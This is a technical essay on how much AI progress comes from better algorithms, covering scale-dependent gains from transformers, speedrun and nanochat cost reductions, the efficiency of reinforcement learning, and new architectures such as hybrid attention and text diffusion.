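gain = C^(a′/a − 1)

where C is the new method's compute. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the gain is C^0.2, so it grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, for every tenfold rise in C. (Measured against the old method's compute, it grows by about 1.5.) Having equal constants means that the methods tie when C is 1, and the unit of compute is a free choice. If they tie at 10^16 FLOP, the comparison looks like this:

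| Compute (FLOP) | New method's reducible loss compared with the old method's | Compute the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5% higher | 0.4 times as much |
| 10^16 | equal | the same |
| 10^18 | 4.5% lower | 2.5 times as much |
| 10^22 | 13% lower | 16 times as much |
| 10^26 | 21% lower | 100 times as much |

A researcher who tried the new method at 10^14 FLOP would conclude that it was worse and drop it. At 10^18 FLOP it would look like another modest improvement, about as good as changing the optimiser, the rule that turns corrections into parameter updates. A developer with 10^26 FLOP could match the old method with one percent of the compute. The actual gap between LSTMs and transformers was wider. With the measured exponents, the gain grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold rise in the transformer's compute.

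A better learner could therefore look ordinary in a small test. Research on speech, for example, found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small scale. One remedy is to train a new design at several sizes and compare slopes as well as losses. In the example above, though, a hundredfold increase in compute changes the new design's reducible loss by less than 5 percent relative to the old method's. Noise or a badly chosen learning rate could easily hide that change.

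### From a gain of 8 to a gain of thousands

To compare their results with the trend line, Gundlach's team extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. Their first version found a total gain of 6,930-fold over the LSTM. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the 2026 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, still gives that number and attributes close to 90 percent of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to scale-dependent changes. A later revision of the full paper cuts the total to 3,360-fold.

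| Change | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 725 times | 352 times |
| Better split of compute between parameters and text | 3.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Mixture-of-experts and other refinements | 2.6 times | about 2.6 times |
| Total | 6,930 times | 3,360 times |

Each total is the product of the rows above it, and the revised total is lower only because its first row is lower. Counted in orders of magnitude, the switch to transformers makes up 72 percent of the revised total and about 75 percent of the original.

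A twofold change in this number isn't surprising, because raising the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.070 would roughly halve the gain after five more tenfold increases in compute. When the team varied the assumptions behind the extrapolation, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer's exponent is fairly well supported, since another group found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 for transformers on similar text. But the team found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, and they acknowledge that other settings might let large LSTMs do better.

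In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the study behind the eight-month halving time, accepts that scale dependence probably explains much of his own result. But he points out that the LSTM runs in the first version used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 rests on a "heroic" extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. The extent of scale dependence might itself change with scale. Ho would like to see the same experiment with much larger runs, but nobody seems to have done it.

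The row for splitting compute comes from a formula, not an experiment. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on a bigger network. DeepMind's Chinchilla work in 2022 showed that the network and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results around 10^20 FLOP and then diverge. At the size of Grok 4's run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer following the old rule would train a network of about 110 trillion parameters on only 740 billion tokens. By the team's formula, a run that followed the Chinchilla rule could match it with about 275 times less compute. No developer would have made a mistake that large, but the example shows how a gain measured against an old method can keep growing with compute even when nobody finds anything new.

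This also makes annual rates of progress depend on the baseline. If a developer adopted a mixture-of-experts transformer once and then only made it bigger each year, Gundlach's team calculates that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would improve by 63 percent a year. It would also stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

The first version of the study reported a total gain of 21,400 by 2025. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this with a gain of 155 for someone whose compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP. It also argues that the study may understate scale dependence. The study assumes that mixture-of-experts designs give a factor of 2 at every scale, but two other scaling studies find factors of 7 at 10^22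 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the factor increases with compute.

### A second set of reruns

A team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory ran the other well-known reruns, which are often attributed to Epoch AI because its newsletter published a summary. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They then trained small copies of GPT-2 at two sizes, with and without each improvement.

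Three compute-independent changes together saved a factor of about 3.5 in compute: layer normalisation, FlashAttention, and rotary embeddings, which give the network each token's position in the text. FlashAttention only makes fuller use of the chip, so part of that saving doesn't come from better learning.

The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse but roughly matched the baseline at the larger of the two sizes. That is consistent with a gain that grows with scale, but two sizes are too few to fit a curve. Some of these changes were versions of attention that save memory, which helps little when a network already fits easily on its chip.

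Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain from the translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-German system, a group of pooled networks, took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a basic transformer beat it with 3.3 × 10^18, or 23 times less. On English to French, a larger transformer matched a similar group with about 50 times less compute. These results put the gain in 2017 at 20 to 50 times, compared with the MIT team's revised extrapolation of 77. The two estimates agree reasonably well, given that they come from different tasks and methods.

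### The NanoGPT speedrun

Both sets of experiments test improvements that researchers already knew about and chose to study, whereas anyone can try anything in the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants compete to train a network of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, when the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Contestants have since improved the record slightly. In 1.43 minutes, eight H100s can do at most about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a billionth of Grok 4's training run.

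Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. One record cut the time substantially by switching to a new attention routine in PyTorch, the standard programming toolkit. Ideas taken directly from papers and software gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas gave a further 3.0-fold, and the contestants' own inventions gave the remaining 1.6-fold. But those inventions include Muon, an optimiser that has since been used to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2. Inventions also became more common over time. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions.

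Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Agents improved how the chips share work, rewrote low-level code and adjusted the training schedule. An agent called Station found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but considers four records too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts or how much compute the four records took.

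The 31-fold speedup in 22 months is far above the threefold a year that statisticians find for pretraining, but it overstates the yearly rate of progress because the contest started from a design close to the GPT-2 of 2019 and many early records applied what the field had learned since. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. Almost all of the gain came from using fewer FLOP, and better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold over the whole contest.

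His own reruns imply almost the same rate for runs of 10^18 FLOP, a 155-fold gain over the eleven years to 2023. He calls this match "suspiciously close", but the two sources agree less well over the years they both cover. For 2019 to 2023, the reruns predict a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some of the speedrun's tricks probably work only on this small task, and the reruns probably left out some useful improvements.

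The contest's tricks save about as much in a network of 1.5 billion parameters as in one of 124 million, or slightly less. This is what one would expect if most improvements help about equally at any size and only a rare one helps more as networks grow. But the range of sizes is narrow, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of the winning tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale.

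### A 600-fold fall in cost

Nanochat, a small open program by Andrej Karpathy, shows a larger fall in cost. It trains a model that matches the largest GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which at $8 per chip per hour comes to about $43,000. The cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or by half every nine months.

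In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes uses nanochat to check his account of progress. He splits the factor of 600 into 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fuller use of the chips and 8 from better data, and stresses that this is only one plausible division. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from a carefully filtered collection of educational text, which surely helps on tests of knowledge.

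Gundlach estimates that the price of a FLOP fell about 11-fold, which would mean software contributed much less. But he uses 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, a speed Nvidia quotes for calculations that can skip zeros. Using the chip's ordinary speed of about 1,000 trillion gives a five- to sixfold fall, close to Byrnes's figure.

The factor for data is harder to estimate. Gundlach notes that GPT-2 probably trained on the same text about ten times, or roughly 100 billion tokens in total. Karpathy's earlier copies matched GPT-2's score on a sentence-completion test with fewer than 30 billion tokens for the largest model and fewer than 10 billion for the smallest. Much of that saving comes from using new text instead of repeating the same text. Gundlach suspects that better text saves only a factor of 2 to 4 when the amount of text stays the same.

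### What counts as algorithmic progress

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given capability by about 4 times a year. He said companies regularly found improvements of 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Byrnes found this baffling, because 4 times a year for seven years compounds to about 16,000-fold, and he thinks even a cautious reading of the claim requires at least 3,000-fold.

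He estimates that the core learning method has improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, not counting the transformer and the correction of how to split compute. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture-of-experts designs, about 1.5 to the small changes that the MIT team tested, and another 2 to tricks the team left out. He thinks the rest of what people call algorithmic progress has other sources. Companies buy better data from human experts, distil large models into small ones, and tune their software to their chips. He credits distillation with most of the fall in the price of running a model at a given level of skill. Some advances, such as reinforcement learning, seem to him impossible to express as efficiency gains.

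Byrnes suspects that chip tuning gets counted twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent of their top speed, buys many more, and finds that communication between them has cut utilisation to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60 percent. This improves the software by a factor of 1.5, but the company's effective compute has grown only in line with its number of chips. Multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 would overstate the growth in effective compute.

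Byrnes revised the essay after several readers objected in the comments, raising his estimate for the core method from 3–5 to 10. One reader pointed out that Amodei was guessing the rate in 2025 and never said it had held for seven years. Byrnes rewrote the passage but doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements to find. Another reader collected published utilisation figures for large training runs, which range from 30 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2024 with no steady rise. This supports Byrnes's point that engineers must keep working just to maintain utilisation, but it weakened his original suggestion that tuning had brought up to a 20-fold gain.

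The same reader objected that the MIT team tested only six innovations, while recent Chinese models combine dozens. A co-author replied that the study covers only 2012 to early 2023 and deliberately leaves out later advances such as Muon. The reader also cited Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, which matched the score of two public 2023 models on a sentence-completion test with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes suggested that data could explain this, since Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind might also have had better unpublished methods in 2021 than outsiders had two years later. Every public rerun is limited because outsiders can't easily tell whether data or unpublished methods explain such a gap.

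Ho, at Epoch AI, guesses much higher than Amodei or Byrnes. He puts the saving at about 10 times a year and says it could be anywhere from 2 to 50. His definition includes data and all the training after pretraining. He agrees that architecture alone can't account for such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and 10 times a year would make the newer model a million times more efficient, although the two designs look fairly similar. Distillation can produce some large savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute (not counting the teacher's own). Even so, Ho isn't convinced that such savings explain the full rate.

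Much of the disagreement disappears once each rate stands next to what it covers:

| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning method since 2018, without the transformer | about 1.3 times |
| Gundlach, from the speedrun | All changes to small runs with fixed data | about 1.6 times |
| Gundlach, with data added | The same, plus better text and better use of it | about 2.2 times |
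| Amodei | Better designs and more efficient use of chips, at a leading company | about 4 times |
| Ho | All training software, including data and reinforcement learning | about 10 times |

Amodei's description doesn't sound as though it includes data, so his rate is still about three times Byrnes's. Amodei can also see private results that Byrnes can't. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and feels strange lecturing Amodei. The public reruns favour Byrnes on small models up to 2023, but they can't show what leading companies have found since then at scales hundreds of millions of times larger.

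### A ceiling or rare large steps

Byrnes cares about the dispute because it bears on an older question about whether people working on a machine learning problem quickly get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. He thinks the history of language models mostly suggests they do, except when the paradigm changes. The reruns fit both parts of that claim. Four now-standard refinements give a small transformer only modest gains over an early one and hardly change the slope of its scaling curve. The switch from LSTMs to transformers helped more than all the other tested improvements combined, and its benefit has grown with every larger run.

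The method may be far from its ceiling even though refinements have brought only small gains. In 2016 a large study of LSTM variants found that none was much better than the standard design, yet language modelling still had much to gain, and the transformer appeared within a year. Small gains from refinement show that a design is well tuned, but changing one component at a time never leads to a design that works on different principles.

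The evidence for rare large steps is also weaker than the totals make it look. It depends on one change of architecture, whose gain in modern runs is extrapolated, and on the correction of a mistaken rule. Mixture-of-experts designs may be a third example if their gains really grow with scale. The reruns also measure only pretraining loss, so they miss reinforcement learning on long reasoning, which Forethought considers probably the largest single leap in AI performance of recent years.

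Still, the record fits a field that advances in rare large steps better than one that is close to a limit. The LSTM was about twenty years old when the transformer replaced it, and the transformer is now nine. Far more people, with far more compute, have looked for the transformer's successor than looked for the LSTM's, which is some evidence that a much better design isn't easy to find. But if the successor's advantage grows with scale, most of them have been testing at sizes where it would seem no better than a transformer. Forethought expects such a method to become easier to notice as experiments get bigger, because at large enough scale even a clumsy implementation would win. If transformers had never been invented, someone who built a bad one today would still beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100.

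## How efficient the reinforcement-learning half is

The reruns of old and new designs compared pretraining losses, so they did not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which helped OpenAI's models improve from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed. Reinforcement learning produced some of the most compute-efficient gains of 2024 and 2025, even though a model may write a million tokens and learn only that it failed. The arithmetic that reconciles these two facts also gives a rough idea of how much compute this stage should get.

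### How one update works

The best-known public method is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems. A grader scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The program then compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above it and a failing one is 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives +1.73 and −0.58. The program works backwards through the network, as in pretraining, and adjusts the parameters to make every token of a passing attempt more likely and every token of a failing attempt less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

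The update gives every token in an attempt the same weight. If the model blundered and then recovered, the update reinforces the blunder too, and only averaging over many attempts separates good steps from bad ones. If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The chips that write the attempts usually run slightly older parameters than the chips that train, and their arithmetic differs a little. The program corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, up to a cap. The method is sensitive to such details. When Khatri's team computed the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, the share of problems their method would eventually solve rose from 52 to 61 percent.

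### One bit per attempt

If a model passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information. This is at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. It reaches one bit when p is 50 percent and falls to 0.47 bits at 10 percent and 0.08 at 1 percent.

The philosopher Toby Ord used this to argue that the whole approach is inefficient in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. DeepSeek's first reasoning model wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition problem. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and yields at most one bit, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or two runs to a million tokens, which lowers the limit to a millionth of a bit per token. In pretraining, picking one token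 from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a well-trained model still gets about 3 bits from each token. That is 30,000 times the limit for the shorter attempts and 3 million times the limit for the longer ones.

The figure of 3 bits is probably too high. OpenAI reached a loss of 0.76 nats on code in 2026, which is about 1.1 bits per token, and some of that is the loss floor. Most of the gap remains after correcting for this.

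A reinforcement-learning run can deliver very little information in total. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on maths for 200 updates, with 512 problems per update and 16 attempts at each. That makes 1.6 million attempts, and at no more than one bit per attempt, the whole run delivered at most 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes. At Ord's figure of 3 bits a token, pretraining gets the same amount from the text of four or five novels, yet the run clearly improved the model's maths.

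Engineers already use this. In a technique called LoRA, they leave the large network unchanged and train a small add-on to it. As Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* points out, using a terabit of parameters to store what a model learned from a megabit of data seems wasteful. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends smaller add-ons for reinforcement learning than for other training, and gives the one-bit argument as the reason.

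### Why so few bits go so far

Ord notes that his argument only sets a ceiling on what a model could learn per token, and that neither method may reach its ceiling. Graders can also award partial credit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He adds that bits differ in value, since knowing whether you solved the task nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment almost never does.

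*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a researcher who at first agreed with Ord, bases its explanation on that difference in value. Reinforcement learning often improves a model noticeably within ten updates, which the author considers basically impossible in pretraining. Next-token prediction provides many more bits, but most are about which word comes next, and they swamp the ones about getting the answer right. As evidence, the author cites the common experience that training a model by next-token prediction on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning. If bits per token were what mattered, it should work much better, because it gets far more bits from much the same text. The essay reports no experiments, and its author calls it speculative.

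A few bits of feedback about a skill are enough when the model is already close to having it, but the model could never learn English from so few. Developers therefore often train the model to predict text in examples that resemble the target task, so that some attempts succeed when reinforcement learning starts.

### What more compute buys

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also from 2025, Ord estimated the returns to compute from charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. When o1 used 100 times as much compute per answer, its score on a maths exam rose from about 20 to 80 percent. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 percent. Going from 20 to 80 percent by scaling reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. A chart of o3's training fits this estimate, with the score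 rising from 26 to 88 percent as compute grew about 10,000 times.

Two older studies estimated that 100 times more pretraining compute, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, helps roughly as much as 1,000 times more compute per answer. Combining the two, Ord concluded that a step of that size would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

If those ratios hold, three tenfold increases in reinforcement learning are worth one tenfold increase in pretraining. When returns follow the logarithm of compute, the value of one more FLOP is inversely proportional to the FLOP already spent. One more FLOP of reinforcement learning is then worth

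(1/3) × (pretraining compute ÷ reinforcement-learning compute)

FLOP of pretraining. For various splits this gives:

| Reinforcement-learning compute, relative to pretraining | Value of one more FLOP there, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33 times |
| 3.75% (DeepSeek's R1-Zero) | 9 times |
| 10% | 3.3 times |
| 33% | equal |
| 100% (Grok 4, judging by xAI's chart) | one third |

One commentator guessed at the end of 2025 that a marginal unit of compute had produced about 30 times as much capability when spent after pretraining as when spent on it. This is consistent with Ord's ratios, which give almost the same number for a model whose reinforcement learning used 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining, roughly where he places the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning was inefficient per tenfold increase in compute, but it was still a very good use of compute because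 those increases were small relative to the total. Going from 1 to 10 percent raises total training compute by only 9 percent.

Ord's warning was about the bottom of the table, where reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining and the next tenfold increase in it multiplies total compute by 5.5. A gain the size of one GPT generation would take a million times Grok 4's compute, which he equated to five new data centres for every chip in xAI's data centre and five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5, after which gains would no longer come from small increases in total compute.

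Capability has kept rising on trend since then, and OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall quickly in early 2026. A company that followed the table would have moved money back to pretraining around that time. But no leading developer publishes how it splits its compute, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### Controlled scaling curves

Reading slopes off a company's launch charts is a shaky way to measure anything, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects. Controlled experiments give better curves, though for much smaller runs. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on theirs and found that the share of problems a model solves after C units of compute follows an S-shaped curve:

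R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers could fit the curve to the first half of a run and predict the second half, including for a run that lasted 100,000 GPU-hours.

Some changes to the method raise B, so the model reaches the same ceiling sooner. One is to keep the chips busy by generating new attempts while the last batch trains. Other changes, such as larger batches and longer answers, raise the ceiling. A larger base model passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

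According to Epoch AI, performance rises more than twice as steeply with compute under ScaleRL, the team's best combination of known tricks, as it does under plain GRPO. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed, so Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold, and his million-fold increase would become a thousand-fold. Nobody outside the companies knows whether such a gain holds at the scale of o3. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI had little reason to economise on this stage while it was a small part of the total cost.

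The two halves of the recipe also depend on each other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same number of percentage points to the share of puzzles solved. Networks with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games also improved faster. A smaller experiment with a language model and maths problems showed the same pattern. A better pretraining method therefore helps both before and during reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss alone will understate its benefit.

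Shen's team also calculated the best way to divide a fixed budget. Their fitted law gives reinforcement learning about 20 percent of the total for a network of 50 million parameters and 28 percent for one of 680 million. The break-even row in the table above corresponds to 25 percent, which falls between these values, but the match may be luck because chess puzzles and commercial chatbots have little in common.

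### Narrow gains

Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning's inefficiency leads it to improve a narrower range of skills. Pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody targeted, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, while reinforcement learning deepens the few that developers choose.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly support this. Training on maths problems made both Qwen and a model from Google's Gemma family better at maths. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse, even though both had trained on the same problems. The trained models usually solved more maths problems than the untrained ones on the first try, but fewer when both got 1,024 tries. Training reduced the average number of distinct strategies Qwen used per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

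This doesn't always happen. On a task called BoxNet, maths training raised Qwen's success rate on a single try from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 percent. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. But Cheng's team proves that a model could show both patterns just by using some strategies it already had more often and others less. If that is mostly what happens, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

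### Getting more from each attempt

An obvious way to fix a sparse reward is to grade every token. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. The penalty for a token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. If the student gave a token 50 percent and the teacher gave it 5 percent, the penalty is ln(10), or about 2.3. If they gave it the same probability, the penalty is zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives an example in which the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, and the wrong final answer got none because it followed from the text before it.

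The Qwen team used 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to raise a small model's score on a maths exam from 55.0 to 67.6 percent. On-policy distillation from the same starting point took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4 percent. In a replication, Thinking Machines Lab estimated that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than ordinary distillation, in which the student copies text that the teacher wrote. The higher figure includes the compute used to produce that text.

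These savings require a teacher, which had to be trained without them. They are therefore better evidence of how efficiently a model can catch up with a stronger one than of how efficiently the strongest models can improve. Having a small model do the inefficient searching may be a way around this. In recent experiments, researchers trained a weak model by reinforcement learning, then used the change in its behaviour as the reward for a stronger model. The stronger model improved more than it did from the same number of direct reinforcement-learning steps.

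Text feedback can also carry more than one bit without a teacher. A failed program usually produces an error message, which contains more information than the word "fail". GEPA, a method that Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model read the record of an attempt, write down what went wrong and propose better instructions for the next one. It beat GRPO on most of their tasks with up to 35 times fewer attempts. But GEPA changes only the model's instructions, not its parameters, so it can't add much to what the model already knows how to do.

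### Learning a new game

Games used to be the standard measure of how much practice a learner needs. DeepMind's 2015 Atari system needed about 38 days of play per game. The Atari 100k test allows two hours, roughly as long as the human testers behind its baseline had practised. EfficientZero, a 2021 system by Weirui Ye and colleagues, averaged 194 percent of the human score within that limit, with a median of 109 percent. It learned to predict how the game would respond, tried out moves in those predictions before choosing one, and reused its recorded play many times. These methods brought it close to the 2015 system's performance with 500 times less play.

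It was still a neural network that learned by gradient descent, so a better method of the same general kind closed most of a gap that had looked enormous. But the techniques haven't carried over to language models, where replaying old attempts works badly, apparently because a heavily pretrained network is so finely tuned that slightly outdated feedback damages it.

The current test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goals that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The scoring divides a human baseline by the number of actions a player needs and squares the result, so a player who uses ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1 percent. The baseline is the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time players. Some games are hard for people too. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 9 of 13 players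 finished one game and only 2 of 12 finished another.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that much of the trouble came from losing earlier reasoning between moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software preserved that reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and an average of 51.7 percent fewer per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 percent, and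 the best entry in the open competition has reached 72.56, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*.

The recipe already produces models that learn an unfamiliar game with less practice than a person needs, at least when the game is small and deterministic. Astra does this by writing down the game's rules as it discovers them. Its parameters don't change, so it has to learn the game again in the next session unless something saves its notes.

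### Which gaps need a different learner

Changes to the existing recipe seem able to close much of the gap in feedback. Denser grading has already saved a factor of ten or more where a teacher exists, and better-tuned reinforcement learning has doubled the slope of the curve in small runs. A model that can work out the rules of a game can presumably also work out which step ruined a failed project, and developers could train it on that diagnosis instead of on a pass-or-fail grade. This matters most for tasks that last weeks, where a single pass-or-fail grade at the end is close to useless.

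Lasting learning from little experience is harder. People can learn to drive in a few dozen hours without getting worse at chess, whereas training on 1.6 million maths attempts made Qwen worse at some unrelated tasks. Developers might avoid the problem by keeping all of a model's experience in its context, the text it can use while working. Three years at 40,000 tokens a day comes to 44 million tokens, and today's contexts hold about a million. If models can't make good use of contexts that long, they will need some way to update their parameters from a few examples without getting worse at other tasks, and nothing in the current recipe does that reliably.

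No improvement to reinforcement learning would do much to close the data gap between a model and a child. A network that starts from random parameters fails every attempt, so its rewards never differ from their average and it learns nothing. It needs pretraining first, during which it reads 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

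## Attempts to build a different learner, and what experts expect

The current recipe needs a huge amount of data and stops learning once training ends, so researchers have tried to build learners without those weaknesses. One that beat a transformer by a wide margin on equal compute would be the most direct evidence that the recipe leaves a lot of room for improvement. The best-measured win so far is about a factor of two, and nobody seems to have run the most radical designs at a scale where they could compete with a large language model.

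### Replacing most of the attention

Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. State-space models and their relatives keep a memory of fixed size, as an LSTM does, so the work only doubles. An LSTM runs slowly on AI chips because each step needs the result of the one before. The newer designs update their memory by a simpler, linear rule, which lets a chip work on many positions in a training text at once.

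One of them, Gated DeltaNet, stores pairs of labels and contents in a grid of numbers. At each token, the network fades the whole grid slightly, erases part of what is stored under the current label, and writes new content there. To look something up, it computes a query and retrieves the contents whose labels resemble that query. The grid has a fixed size, so a long text eventually overfills it.

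Hybrid models mix such layers with ordinary attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three of every four attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with Gated DeltaNet. On small programming exercises, a plain transformer failed to track a variable that changed many times, a pure Gated DeltaNet model failed to retain entries from a long list, and a hybrid handled both tasks.

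In pretraining, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a broad exam, with 49 percent fewer, which makes it 1.5 to 2 times as efficient in compute. Because the team had also changed a few training settings, it ran a cleaner test on networks of 60 million to 1 billion parameters with identical data. The two designs had the same scaling exponents within error, but the hybrid's constant on the data term was 12 percent lower. With an exponent of 0.22, it needs 1.8 times fewer tokens to bring that term to the same level. The full fit projects a token saving of 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion. The 70-billion figure is an extrapolation, and at 10^22 FLOP the error range on the hybrid's advantage in loss includes zero.

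So the hybrid is more like the refinements the MIT team tested than the switch from LSTMs, which changed the slope of the curve. Its larger advantage is that it is cheaper to run. On a text of 32,000 tokens, a common type of attention layer keeps 128 megabytes in memory, while a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps about one. Alibaba's Qwen team, the Kimi team at Moonshot and Nvidia have all trained hybrids, so companies are already replacing much of the original transformer.

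### Filling in blanks

Text diffusion changes the order in which a model writes. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text and the network guesses them. To write, the model starts from a row of blanks and fills in those it is most confident about, often several at a time, until none are left. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that open diffusion models write about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary ones at comparable accuracy, and that commercial developers report up to 10 times.

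The drawback is training. Nie and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a diffusion model needs 16 times a transformer's compute to reach the same loss. Wang's team trained about 1,700 models with up to 10^20 FLOP each and found that the multiple depends heavily on the design:

| Diffusion design | Training compute needed to match a transformer |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored over random filling orders | 17.8 times |
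| The same models, scored in the order they actually use | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, with separate layers for reading and filling in | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

In the last three designs, the model writes blocks from left to right and fills in blanks only within the current block. With blocks of one token, this would be ordinary next-token prediction. Most of the improvement therefore comes from making diffusion more like next-token prediction.

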